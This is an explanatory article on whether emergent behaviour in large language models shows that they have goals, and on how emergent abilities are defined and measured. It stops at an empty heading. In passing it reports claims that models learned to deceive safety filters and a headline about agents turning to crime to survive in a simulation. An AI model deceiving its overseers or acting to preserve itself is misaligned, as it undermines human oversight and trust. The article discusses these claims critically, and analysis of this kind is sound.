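# Emergent behaviour and goals in large AI models

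## The inference from emergent behaviour to goals

Emergence is the appearance, in a whole, of properties that its parts lack. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The word became common in artificial intelligence in the early 2020s, when it was used for things that large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) did that nobody had programmed or foreseen. Some of this behaviour looks purposeful, and many people conclude from it that the models have goals of their own. Others reply that emergent behaviour is only a pattern in a lot of arithmetic, and that patterns have no goals. Both conclusions depend on an assumption that is seldom stated.

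### Where a language model's behaviour comes from

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text and gives a probability for each token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. After "peanut butter and", the likely token is "jelly". To write a paragraph, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

The function is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another. A large model has billions or trillions of weights, which start out random. In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. As CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains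 in a piece on emergent abilities, programmers write the learning procedure. They don't enter facts such as that apples grow on trees or rules such as that the verb "bring" needs an object, though trained models handle both, so people find out what a new model can do by trying it.

Two later stages matter more for the question of goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes both. In the first, reinforcement learning, developers score the model's outputs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Because this training rewards results, it can strengthen whatever steps led to a good score, including steps that no developer intended. Developers then add "scaffolding", software that gives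 the model memory, a web browser and control of a computer, and feeds the result of each action back in as new text. A model with scaffolding is an AI agent. A user gives it a goal in ordinary language, and it works towards that goal with little supervision.

By late 2026 such agents can do long pieces of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates them by how long a person would need for the tasks they can finish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The agents themselves may need far less time. Agents do worse where success is a matter of judgment. When models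 tried to design new evaluations for METR, its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Still, an agent that finishes a week's work makes many choices that no human specified, so observers have more behaviour in which to see a purpose.

### "A mind of its own"

When the American television programme *60 Minutes* visited Google in April 2023, the reporter Scott Pelley told viewers that some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have" (transcript in CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). His example was a Google program that could translate Bengali after a few prompts, although, he said, nobody had trained it to know the language. Retellings went further, such as Al-Sibai's article for the website Futurism, which began "Like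 a human possessed". Yet James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, had said "There's nobody there" of the company's chatbot in the same broadcast.

Describing models as "teaching themselves" implies that they gave themselves their unexpected skills, which makes them sound like people. CSET objects that no scientific definition of emergence ever included self-teaching. The legal scholar Daria Kim documents the same inference in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?* (2024), quoting commentators who find emergent behaviour "exciting and a bit scary" or akin to "magic" and "alchemy", and who conflate it with the idea that AI acquires "a mind of its own". Cloaking Inequity's blog post *AI Code Red* (2025) makes the inference when it says that models learned to deceive safety filters "to achieve a goal" and adds, "No one programmed them to lie".

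### The argument and its fourth premise

Written out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. The system does X.
2. Nobody programmed or predicted X.
3. X looks aimed at an outcome.
4. Only an aim of the system's own explains unplanned behaviour that looks aimed.
5. So the system has a goal of its own.

The conclusion does follow from the premises. The trouble is how little the first three contribute.

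A statement that an AI system does something can describe a capability, meaning what the system can do, or a propensity, meaning what it tends to do when it has the choice. A model that writes a convincing lie at a novelist's request has shown a capability, while one that lies to its own user, unasked, in one conversation out of fifty has shown a propensity, which is the kind of evidence that bears on goals. Most research on emergence in language models has measured capabilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. Being able to add doesn't show that a model tends to add when it has the choice. CSET points out that tests can generally show that a capability is present but not that it is absent. The same is true of propensities, and one that appears only in rare circumstances is at least as easy to miss.

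TDWI (2026), an organisation that trains data professionals, writes, "Nobody programmed these capabilities in." That is true of nearly everything a language model does. If it were a sign of goals, then spelling a word correctly or getting a date wrong would be a sign of goals too. "Nobody predicted it" applies to fewer behaviours, but it is mainly a claim about what forecasters expected.

People readily see aims in behaviour. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, viewers watched triangles and circles move and described pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Headlines now describe software in similar terms. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* includes the supposed motive in its title, though the article also raises the question of whether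 agents would act the same way outside the simulation. These examples don't show that the appearance of aims is always wrong, since viewers of a real chase would also report pursuit and be right.

The remaining premise, premise 4, is that only an aim of the system's own could explain such behaviour. Defending it requires ruling out other sources for the apparent aim, such as the people who set up the training. *60 Minutes* also filmed football-playing robots at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Engineers had used motion capture to teach the program to move like a human, but they gave the robots only the goal of scoring, with no tactics. At first the players all ran after the ball together. With practice they began to pass and to block for one another, and Raia Hadsell, who led the research, spoke of coordination "emerging in the play". Nobody planned the passing, but it served the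 goal the engineers had chosen.

A language model might also seem purposeful because of the text it was trained on. When the CBS team asked Google's chatbot Bard why it helps people, it replied, "because it makes me happy". Manyika attributed this sort of reply to patterns that models build from books and novels, into which people have put their feelings and ideas. Text about people is full of characters who want something and scheme to get it, so a good predictor of text will produce scheming characters too. An agent may also seem to have a goal because the user gave it one, since an agent instructed to finish a report by noon will behave much as if it wanted to do so.

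A defender of premise 4 can reply that these explanations say where a goal came from, and that a goal from outside can still belong to the system that now has it. If parents raise a child to be honest, the honesty is still the child's. Similarly, training the robots to score may have made scoring their goal. So a goal "of its own" could mean one that started in the system or one that the system now has, wherever it started. The defender can also claim that a goal is the best explanation, rather than the only one, of behaviour that keeps heading for the same outcome when circumstances change. That argument is much better, but it is a different one, because it needs evidence about what the system does when someone moves the obstacles. Showing that a behaviour is emergent does not provide that evidence.

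### The opposite inference

People who find talk of machine minds silly often draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model's behaviour arises from numbers that interact under fixed rules, and that anyone who knew all the numbers and rules could in principle derive the behaviour. In their view, behaviour that follows from such parts is mere pattern, so the model has no goal.

Kim argues that a trained network can make predictions that no single artificial neuron can, just as a building gives shelter and a brick does not. She calls this capacity weakly emergent, meaning that it arises from the bottom up and that the interactions of the parts fully explain it. Strong emergence would require new "top-down" powers that the parts lack, and Kim counts agency and mental states among those powers. Since networks show no sign of these powers, she concludes that crediting a network with human-like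 agency or personality is as bizarre as personifying crystal growth.

The argument depends on the assumption that agency would have to be one of the new powers. But having a goal might instead be like giving shelter, which is a real property of a suitably arranged whole. In that case, one could accept everything Kim says about neural networks and still wonder whether some of them have goals. (She might answer that her target is *human-like* agency, which is a stronger thing.) The assumption also raises doubts about human goals, because if an origin in simple interacting parts rules out goals for a network, it is hard to see why it would not rule them out for a brain. An opinion piece from Mind Matters (2025) illustrates the problem. It equates emergence with epiphenomenalism, the view that the mind is a by-product of the brain and has no effects of its own, and concludes that on this view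 people "do not have goals, desires, or plans" either. Most scientists and philosophers who speak of emergence do not mean epiphenomenalism.

### Intention and intentionality

"Intentional" has two meanings in this debate, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one for evidence of the other. An intention is an agent's commitment to act in a certain way, which guides what the agent does. Intentionality, in philosophy, means being *about* something, as beliefs and sentences are. A road map of Kenya has intentionality because it is about Kenya, but it has no intentions.

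Freire and colleagues discuss a case where the difference matters. The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that linguistic forms have functions, and that a form is about something when it performs its function by mapping onto some state of the world. Grindrod applies this to language models, and argues that their words have intentionality because the models produce them by exploiting a mapping between their internal states and the world. Freire and colleagues point out that even if he is right, the theory doesn't settle whether the model does any of this *intentionally*. A model's sentence might be about Paris even if the model has no purpose in producing it. Theories of goals differ on whether a goal needs a full intention or something less.

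### Four questions behind one word

The word "emergent" makes all of this harder to sort out, because people use it to answer four separate questions.

Whether a behaviour is unexpected depends on the observer, so the answer can change while the model stays the same. For example, a skill that surprises a reporter may be routine to an engineer.

Whether a skill was untrained depends on what the training data contained. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, found at least four uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. Two of them are opposites, since one covers properties that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it for them, and the other covers properties that it learned from its training data. "Not trained for it" can itself mean either that the data held nothing relevant to the skill, or that it did and the developers were unaware. Rogers and Luccioni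 knew of no evidence for any property that is emergent in the stricter sense of having nothing relevant in the data, since nobody had a method for tracing outputs back to the training text in enough detail. They remark that in the looser sense, training becomes "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". The Bengali story almost certainly fits the looser sense. A few prompts cannot contain the vocabulary of a language, so the program must have learned it from earlier text, whatever anyone believed that text contained.

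A third question, the one complexity scientists care about, is whether the system as a whole has a new organisation. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system has reorganised so that a few summary variables are enough to predict its behaviour without tracking its parts. Economists, for example, forecast recessions from prices and unemployment without following every household. On this account, emergence requires neither surprise nor a sudden jump in performance. A test score alone cannot establish it, because researchers have to look inside the network for the new organisation.

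A behaviour can emerge without serving any purpose. Krakauer and colleagues mention quartz, which produces a voltage under pressure. This effect is a collective property of the atoms that did not result from design, learning or selection, and it has no purpose until someone finds a use for it. A pocket calculator's arithmetic, by contrast, was planned by engineers and surprises nobody, and it serves the user's purposes. Even if an observer is sure that a language model's behaviour serves some end, they still have to work out whether that end is the developer's, the user's or the model's.

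## What emergence means in philosophy and science

Philosophers were using the word "emergent" in the 1870s, in arguments about chemistry and life. They and later scientists have defined it in several ways, so someone who calls a model's behaviour emergent may be making a modest claim about how hard it is to predict, or a radical one about the laws of nature.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, the general notion of emergence combines dependence and autonomy. An emergent property depends on the parts of the thing that has it but is also in some sense independent of them. Definitions differ mainly over the sense in which it is independent.

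### Salt, water and the British emergentists

John Stuart Mill noticed in 1843 that causes combine in two ways. When two tugs pull a barge, its motion is the sum of the motions each would produce alone. But when hydrogen and oxygen combine, they form water, which behaves like neither gas. Hydrogen burns and oxygen feeds fires, while water puts them out. George Henry Lewes later called effects like the barge's motion "resultant" and effects like water "emergent". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewes saw emergence as a relation between the properties of a thing and those of its parts.

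The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made the idea precise in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives* (1925), where he asked whether the differences between kinds of matter, such as living and lifeless things or oxygen and silver, are ultimate. He held that a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of how the parts behave separately and in other combinations. One of his examples was common salt. If its behaviour is emergent, a chemist who knew everything about sodium, chlorine and their other compounds would still have to examine some salt to find out what it does. The chemist would then have to add a new law of nature, which Broad called "trans-ordinal", linking this arrangement of atoms to this behaviour. The rival view, Mechanism, needs only one kind of material and one basic law for every particle. Broad granted in *The Mind and its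 Place in Nature* (1925) that the "unity and tidiness" of Mechanism were attractive.

Within a few years, physicists were using quantum mechanics to explain why atoms bond, and salt no longer looked like a good example for Broad's theory. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* reports that Brian McLaughlin, a historian of the movement, judges the theory coherent but currently unsupported by empirical evidence. Broad's idea is now known as strong emergence.

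Scientists took up a version of emergence that needs no new laws. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all matter, including human minds and bodies, but denied that someone who knew those laws could work out everything else from them. His main evidence was broken symmetry, in which a large collection of simple objects loses a symmetry that the forces between them have. For example, the laws that govern the atomic magnets in iron favour no direction in space, but the atoms in a magnetised bar line up, so the bar has a north pole. To describe the bar, a physicist needs the concept of overall magnetisation, which doesn't apply to a single atom. Each science needs its own concepts for the same reason, so Anderson wrote that "Psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry."

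### A glider in the Game of Life

With real materials there is always some doubt about whether anyone knows all the laws. There is none in the Game of Life, because the mathematician John Conway made the laws up. The "game" has no players. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of them alive or dead, and time moves in steps. What happens to a cell depends on its eight neighbours at the previous step:

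- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise it dies.

Neither rule has anything to do with movement. But the five living cells below, which enthusiasts call a glider, change like this:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
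. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0, the top cell and the cell at the left end of the row of three each have only one living neighbour, so they die. Two dead cells have exactly three living neighbours and come alive. After four steps, the original shape reappears one cell lower and one cell to the right, so the pattern has moved even though the cells are fixed in place.

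This gives a law that a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps if nothing is in the way. A person can divide 4,000 by four to work out that, after 4,000 steps, the glider will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right. A computer that works cell by cell gets the same answer, but even on a board just big enough for the journey, it has to update about a million cells 4,000 times.

Saying that a glider wants to reach the corner of the board is either redundant or wrong. If this is only a colourful way to state the law, it adds nothing to what the law predicts. If it means more, it should imply that the glider adjusts when something goes wrong, because a person who wants to get somewhere will usually walk round an obstacle. Gliders neither avoid obstacles nor recover from damage. Some patterns, called eaters, destroy any glider that hits them, and a glider on course for an eater carries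 straight on. If someone switches off a glider's top cell at step 0, the other four cells turn within three steps into a ring of six that never moves again.

### Derivable only by simulation

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gave the modest kind of emergence its best-known definition. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system, applying the rules step by step. The Game of Life is also the paper's main example.

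Another pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, is named after the letter it resembles. It spreads in all directions, scattering debris and throwing off gliders. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run it. It stops after 1,103 steps, in a stable state that just fits into a region of 51 cells by 109. By contrast, *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* describes a simpler game in which a dead cell comes alive if any neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. Anyone can see without running it that a single living cell will become a steadily growing square, so that game contains no weak emergence.

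Under Bedau's definition, the motion of a lone glider is not weakly emergent, because four steps are enough to work out where it will be at any later time. Whether a random scatter of living cells will soon produce a glider usually is weakly emergent. The philosopher David Chalmers defines weak emergence as what is *unexpected* given the rules for the parts, and he does count gliders. People can therefore agree on every fact about the board and still disagree about what is emergent.

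Bedau says that even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step, so the need for simulation does not come from human limitations. He admits that nobody has proved this need for the R pentomino, so the claim rests on the failure to find a shortcut. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports a more basic objection from the philosopher Jessica Wilson, that a definition based on what one can derive concerns only knowledge, not what exists.

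Bedau's later paper contains a partial answer. It compares a messy pattern that happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders with a "glider gun", which sends one out every 46 steps. The only explanation of the messy pattern's gliders is the history of all the cells involved. The gun's gliders have a further explanation, because the gun would have produced the same stream even if someone had destroyed the first six, and so would another gun of the same kind. Similarly, when a transit strike jams the roads and everyone in an office is late, they would also have been late with different cars in front of them. Bedau concludes that guns and jams belong to the structure of the world, while the messy pattern is emergent only in the sense that people have trouble following it. That seems right, but it means that weak emergence is not remarkable in itself, and Bedau allows that even a knife's power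 to slice bread may qualify.

### Temperature, quartz and maps between levels

Definitions based on surprise have the further problem that surprise needs someone to be surprised, as *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) points out. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, try to do without the observer. They start with two theories of the same system. The detailed theory has states *a* and a rule *E*<sub>α</sub> for moving them forward in time, and the large-scale theory has states *b* and a rule *E*<sub>β</sub>. A map Φ turns each detailed state into a summary. The large-scale theory emerges from the detailed one if

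Φ(*E*<sub>α</sub>(*a*)) = *E*<sub>β</sub>(Φ(*a*)).

In words, running the details forward and then summarising gives the same answer as summarising first and running the summary forward. For the glider, Φ finds the pattern and reports its position. One can run all the cells for four steps and then read off the position, or read off the position now and add one diagonal move, and the results agree. (In most real cases they agree only approximately and in suitable conditions.)

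This kind of summarising is called coarse-graining, and the resulting large-scale theory is called an effective theory. Most summaries fail the test. For example, if a summary records only the number of living cells on the board, a count of five could mean a glider, which will always have five cells, or an R pentomino, which will soon have many more, so the count alone is not enough to predict later counts.

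Carroll and Parola sort the cases that pass, along with one that doesn't, into the following types:

| Type | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | The detailed theory has no separate parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each large-scale thing consists of particular parts, and a short formula gives the summary | A fluid from its molecules |
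| 1b, incompressible | The same, but the map is little shorter than a list of cases | A glider |
| 2, nonlocal | The large-scale theory includes things that no local group of parts makes up | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The details don't settle all the large-scale variables | Consciousness, on some theories |

Only the last is close to strong emergence. The others are all varieties of weak emergence.

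Temperature is a simple case. A litre of air contains more than 10<sup>22</sup> molecules, but a short formula gives the temperature of any such collection from the molecules' average energy of motion. Once people learn that gases consist of molecules, the behaviour of gases makes sense to them. A glider has no similarly short formula, since its definition has to spell out the arrangements of cells. Carroll and Parola suggest that this is why gliders surprise people more than fluids do. They use the length of the shortest program that computes the map as an objective proxy for surprise.

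The voltage that quartz produces under pressure depends on arrangement in a different way. The crystal's positive and negative charges are positioned so that squeezing it shifts them apart. Temperature, the voltage and the glider are all properties of wholes that follow from the parts, but only the glider tempts people to say that it wants something, because it moves. The temptation comes from how the glider looks, and a greater degree of emergence does not make it stronger.

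A learner with unlimited computing power could ignore gliders and simulate every cell. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observe that a learner with limited power does better to learn which kinds of object appear on the board and how they behave. The learner's model can then contain more structure than the two rules that generated the data. Neural networks also have limited computing power, so forming coarse-grained descriptions of what they are trained to predict can help them.

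### Strong emergence and the exclusion argument

Chalmers (2006), in *Strong and weak emergence*, warns that "emergence" covers two quite different concepts that people must keep apart. In the forerunner of that chapter, *Varieties of Emergence* (Chalmers, 2002), he calls a phenomenon *strongly* emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a similar distinction between a weak form, which is compatible with the view that everything is physical, and a strong form, which is not.

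Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case of strong emergence, consciousness. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. Many philosophers disagree. Chalmers thinks everything else, from chemistry to economics, would follow from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness.

The best-known objection to strong emergence comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, who should not be confused with the legal scholar Daria Kim. Suppose that Ana has a toothache, that the toothache is strongly emergent, and that it makes her put a hand to her jaw. Five assumptions then come into conflict:

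1. *Dependence.* The state of Ana's brain cells settles whether she has a toothache.
2. *Distinctness.* The toothache is still something over and above the activity of those cells, with causal powers of its own.
3. *Efficacy.* The toothache causes a physical event, the firing of the nerve cells that move her hand.
4. *Closure.* Earlier physical activity was already a sufficient cause of that firing.
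5. *Exclusion.* An event with one sufficient cause does not have a second, separate one, except in rare coincidences such as two assassins' bullets arriving together.

If the earlier physical activity was enough to make the nerve cells fire, there was nothing left for the toothache to cause. Anyone who believes in strong emergence therefore has to give up one of the five.

Bedau responds by giving up distinctness. When an ocean wave knocks down a sandcastle, the wave and its water molecules are not competing causes, because the wave is those molecules moving together. This reply works for waves, traffic jams and glider guns, but not for strong emergence, because distinctness is what made the toothache strongly emergent.

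A believer in strong emergence can deny closure instead. Chalmers sees nothing incoherent in laws that apply only to certain large-scale arrangements of matter, and he mentions quantum measurement, on some interpretations, as a possible example. Carroll and Parola describe such a law by adding a term to the equation for each particle. The term is zero in experiments with a few particles but nonzero in special arrangements such as a brain, so electrons in Ana's head would behave differently from electrons in a laboratory. Carroll and Parola consider this possible, but they see no reason in present physics to expect it and many reasons to doubt it.

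If we give up efficacy, a toothache hurts but never makes anyone do anything. Giving up exclusion gives every such movement two complete causes that always happen to coincide, which is hard to believe.

If a machine had a strongly emergent goal that affected its behaviour, the machine would do things that its circuits and program did not account for, and engineers would look for a fault. A language model's weights, its input and the random numbers that select its tokens determine its output through arithmetic. Closure may be a debatable assumption about brains, but computer chips are designed to satisfy it. Strongly emergent goals are therefore a very poor explanation of anything a language model does.

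Models may have goals even if none of their properties are strongly emergent, unless goals have to be strongly emergent. Daria Kim assumes something like this in arguing against agency in neural networks. But Chalmers's case for strong emergence is about what experience feels like, not specifically about the pursuit of outcomes. Strong emergence might be relevant to whether a machine could feel a desire, which matters to anyone who thinks a real goal requires a felt desire. Even then, strong emergence would not be enough for a goal, because on Chalmers's view the experience of seeing red is strongly emergent, and that experience isn't aimed at anything.

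### Five conditions for emergence

Krakauer and colleagues, who are complexity scientists, are interested in weak emergence. On their account, the few summary variables that predict a system's behaviour must "screen off" the details, meaning that once someone knows those variables, knowing more about the parts doesn't usefully improve the prediction. For example, an engineer who knows the pressure and flow in a pipe gains nothing by also knowing the position of one water molecule.

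They list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold. *Scaling* means that adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description, as when enough molecules make a fluid. *Criticality* is a rapid change of organisation at some threshold, such as water freezing. The other three conditions suit systems that process information. *Compression* means that the system itself uses a compressed representation and performs better because of it. *Novel bases* are new basic elements that serve as an internal alphabet for encoding regularities. *Generalisation* is the use of capabilities from one task to solve different ones.

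Criticality is easy to confuse with a sudden jump in test scores. Krakauer and colleagues point out that a computer program's success would not be emergent just because the program failed every test until a programmer added the last loop and then passed them all.

One of Krakauer and colleagues' candidates for emergence by compression is a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although its data contained no boards. Other researchers have described what it learned as a "bag of heuristics", which would be less compact than a proper model of the board. Krakauer and colleagues also thought there was only weak evidence that the network relied on this representation. They therefore hesitated to describe even this small, much-studied case as emergence.

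### Does training rule emergence out?

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two settings in which people speak of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple parts follow simple rules and produce something complicated, as in physics and chemistry. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system takes up structure from a complicated environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Ant trails and flocks of birds also belong in this second group, because evolution shaped the ants and the birds.

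It is doubtful whether the word "emergence" applies to knowledge-in systems. Krakauer and colleagues write that if training in effect programs a behaviour into a network, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". They add that claims of emergence become weaker the more information about the world the training text already holds. In the extreme case, the network would match its data detail by detail and contain no summary of it.

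But training usually scores only a network's output, not how the network produces it. Two networks could add numbers equally well, one by storing a huge table of sums and the other by carrying digits. Only the second uses a compact method, and its developers didn't specify that method. Its internal organisation could be emergent even though the developers were training it to add correctly. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have coarse-grained properties of this kind.

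Bedau's 1997 paper gives a good example of weak emergence produced by selection. In a computer model devised by Norman Packard, simple agents wander over a grid, gather resources and reproduce. Their genes control how they respond to their surroundings, and in one version a further gene sets how often an agent's offspring mutate. Nobody chose a target for the mutation rate, but in a typical run it fell until it clustered between about one in a thousand and one in a hundred, close to the values at which earlier runs had produced the fittest populations. Partway through another run, the experimenters scrambled every agent's behavioural genes. The mutation rate rose sharply, then returned to its old level after the agents had become good at finding resources again. Bedau classes this pattern as weakly emergent because only simulation reveals it.

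The population recovered from damage, which the glider could not do. Recovery alone doesn't give it a goal, because nothing in the model represents the mutation rate as a target, but it does suggest that selection matters more than emergence here. Selection keeps whatever produces a certain result, so it tends to create systems that still produce that result when conditions change. A trained network, unlike quartz, has a history of selection. That history makes "emergent" an awkward word for a language model's behaviour, and it also makes purpose a more serious possibility.

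Another way to reconcile emergence with training is to define it by the designers' goals. Chalmers (1990) tried out several definitions in *Thoughts on emergence*, an internet post he later reprinted. In one, a property is emergent if it arises in a designed system but was not among the designer's goals. His example is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. On this definition, a chatbot's fluency is not emergent, because its developers wanted it, but a habit of lying to users would be. This comes close to what journalists often mean by the word. However, the definition classifies behaviour by the developers' aims, and a behaviour they did not intend might be directed at some other goal or at none.

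### Purpose in the definitions

Only that proposal refers to purpose, and it concerns the designer's goals, not the system's. Broad discussed teleology, the appearance of purpose in living things, under a separate heading from emergence. One can show that a property is underivable, derivable only by simulation or captured by a good summary without asking whether it has a purpose.

The definitions don't exclude purpose either. A heart's purpose is to pump blood, which none of its cells can do alone. Human desires may be an even closer parallel. Krakauer and colleagues call folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, "in many ways a successful effective theory". If Ana wants to meet her sister's train at six, her friends can predict that she will be at the station without knowing anything about her neurons. If they hear that the road is closed,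 they will expect her to find another way. That sort of prediction failed for the glider. Carroll and Parola likewise treat mental states as possible large-scale variables, which depend on the state of the whole brain without belonging to any one group of cells.

If that is right, wanting something is an emergent property in the weak sense, so calling a pattern "merely emergent" does not show that it isn't a desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" extends this way of predicting people to other systems. Describing a language model in terms of goals is useful if it lets us predict what the model will do in new circumstances when the best description without goals does not.

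## How emergent abilities are measured in language models

Most research on emergence in language models has studied skills rather than goals. Researchers gave the same tests to models of different sizes and looked for skills that only the larger ones had. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so nobody could have predicted it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

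The sudden appearance of skills was surprising because the same models improve steadily and very predictably at predicting text. During pretraining, developers track the *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 0.05 if it was 0.95. The average loss over a lot of text falls smoothly as developers use more computation, and Wei and colleagues note that this pattern, called a scaling law, holds over more than seven orders of magnitude.

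### Scaling curves

To look for an emergent ability, researchers take a family of models that share a design but differ in size, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 or Google's LaMDA. They usually test the models by few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples followed by a new question, and the model's weights don't change. They then plot each model's score against the amount of computation used to train it. If an ability is emergent, scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of compute and then climb.

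Arithmetic is the standard example of an emergent ability. On a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives scores for three-digit addition alone: 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

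How surprising the last score is depends on the extrapolation method. A straight line through the first two scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches only about 31% at 175 billion parameters. But scores that run from 0 to 100% often follow an S-shaped curve. Fitting the line to the logarithm of the odds of a right answer assumes such a curve and predicts 99%. Two data points are too few to tell which method to trust.

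Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they help only large models. One is chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that this technique made smaller models worse at grade-school mathematics problems and larger ones much better.

Flat performance across model sizes is poor evidence that larger models will never gain an ability. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on one version of a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its architecture might be the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar architecture, later scored well above chance.

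Wei and colleagues note that emergence does not depend on size alone. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 and LaMDA models more than twice its size did not, perhaps because it had better training data. Many abilities also do not emerge in this sense. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Wei's remark that many improve smoothly with size, some get worse, and others never rise above chance. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) treats emergence as a property of a combination of model, task, scoring method and prompt, and a change in any of the four can remove it. It therefore makes little sense to ask at what size "addition" emerges.

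### Changing the scoring method

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the appearance of emergent abilities was mostly due to the scoring method. Suppose the answer to a sum is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. If the test gives a mark only when the whole answer is right, the model's expected score is *p*<sup>5</sup>. If the test counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is 5(1 − *p*).

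| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.0003 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

The first two steps in the table are the same size. Going from 0.2 to 0.5 removes one and a half wrong tokens, and so does going from 0.5 to 0.8. But the first step adds only three percentage points to the chance of a fully correct answer, while the second adds thirty. A model family that improves steadily at each token will therefore seem to learn addition suddenly. (The calculation treats the tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they are not, but they think the approximation is good enough.)

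The size of the test matters too. At *p* = 0.2, the model gets about one answer in 3,000 completely right, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions and appear unable to add at all.

Multiple-choice tests can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a question has two options, and successively larger models give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.48, 0.52 and 0.60. The usual scoring method gives a mark if the right option has the highest probability, so the models score 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the right one, changes more smoothly, falling from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.23 and 0.16.

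Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. They first rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens would have to change to make each one right, and the sudden improvement became gradual. They then marked whole answers again but used many more questions, and even the smallest model scored above chance.

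"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) examined published results from BIG-Bench. People had labelled abilities as emergent under only four of 39 scoring methods, and two of these, exact match and the usual multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The researchers also produced the effect deliberately in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported sudden jumps before, by choosing a scoring method harsh enough to make abilities appear suddenly.

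### Objections to the mirage argument

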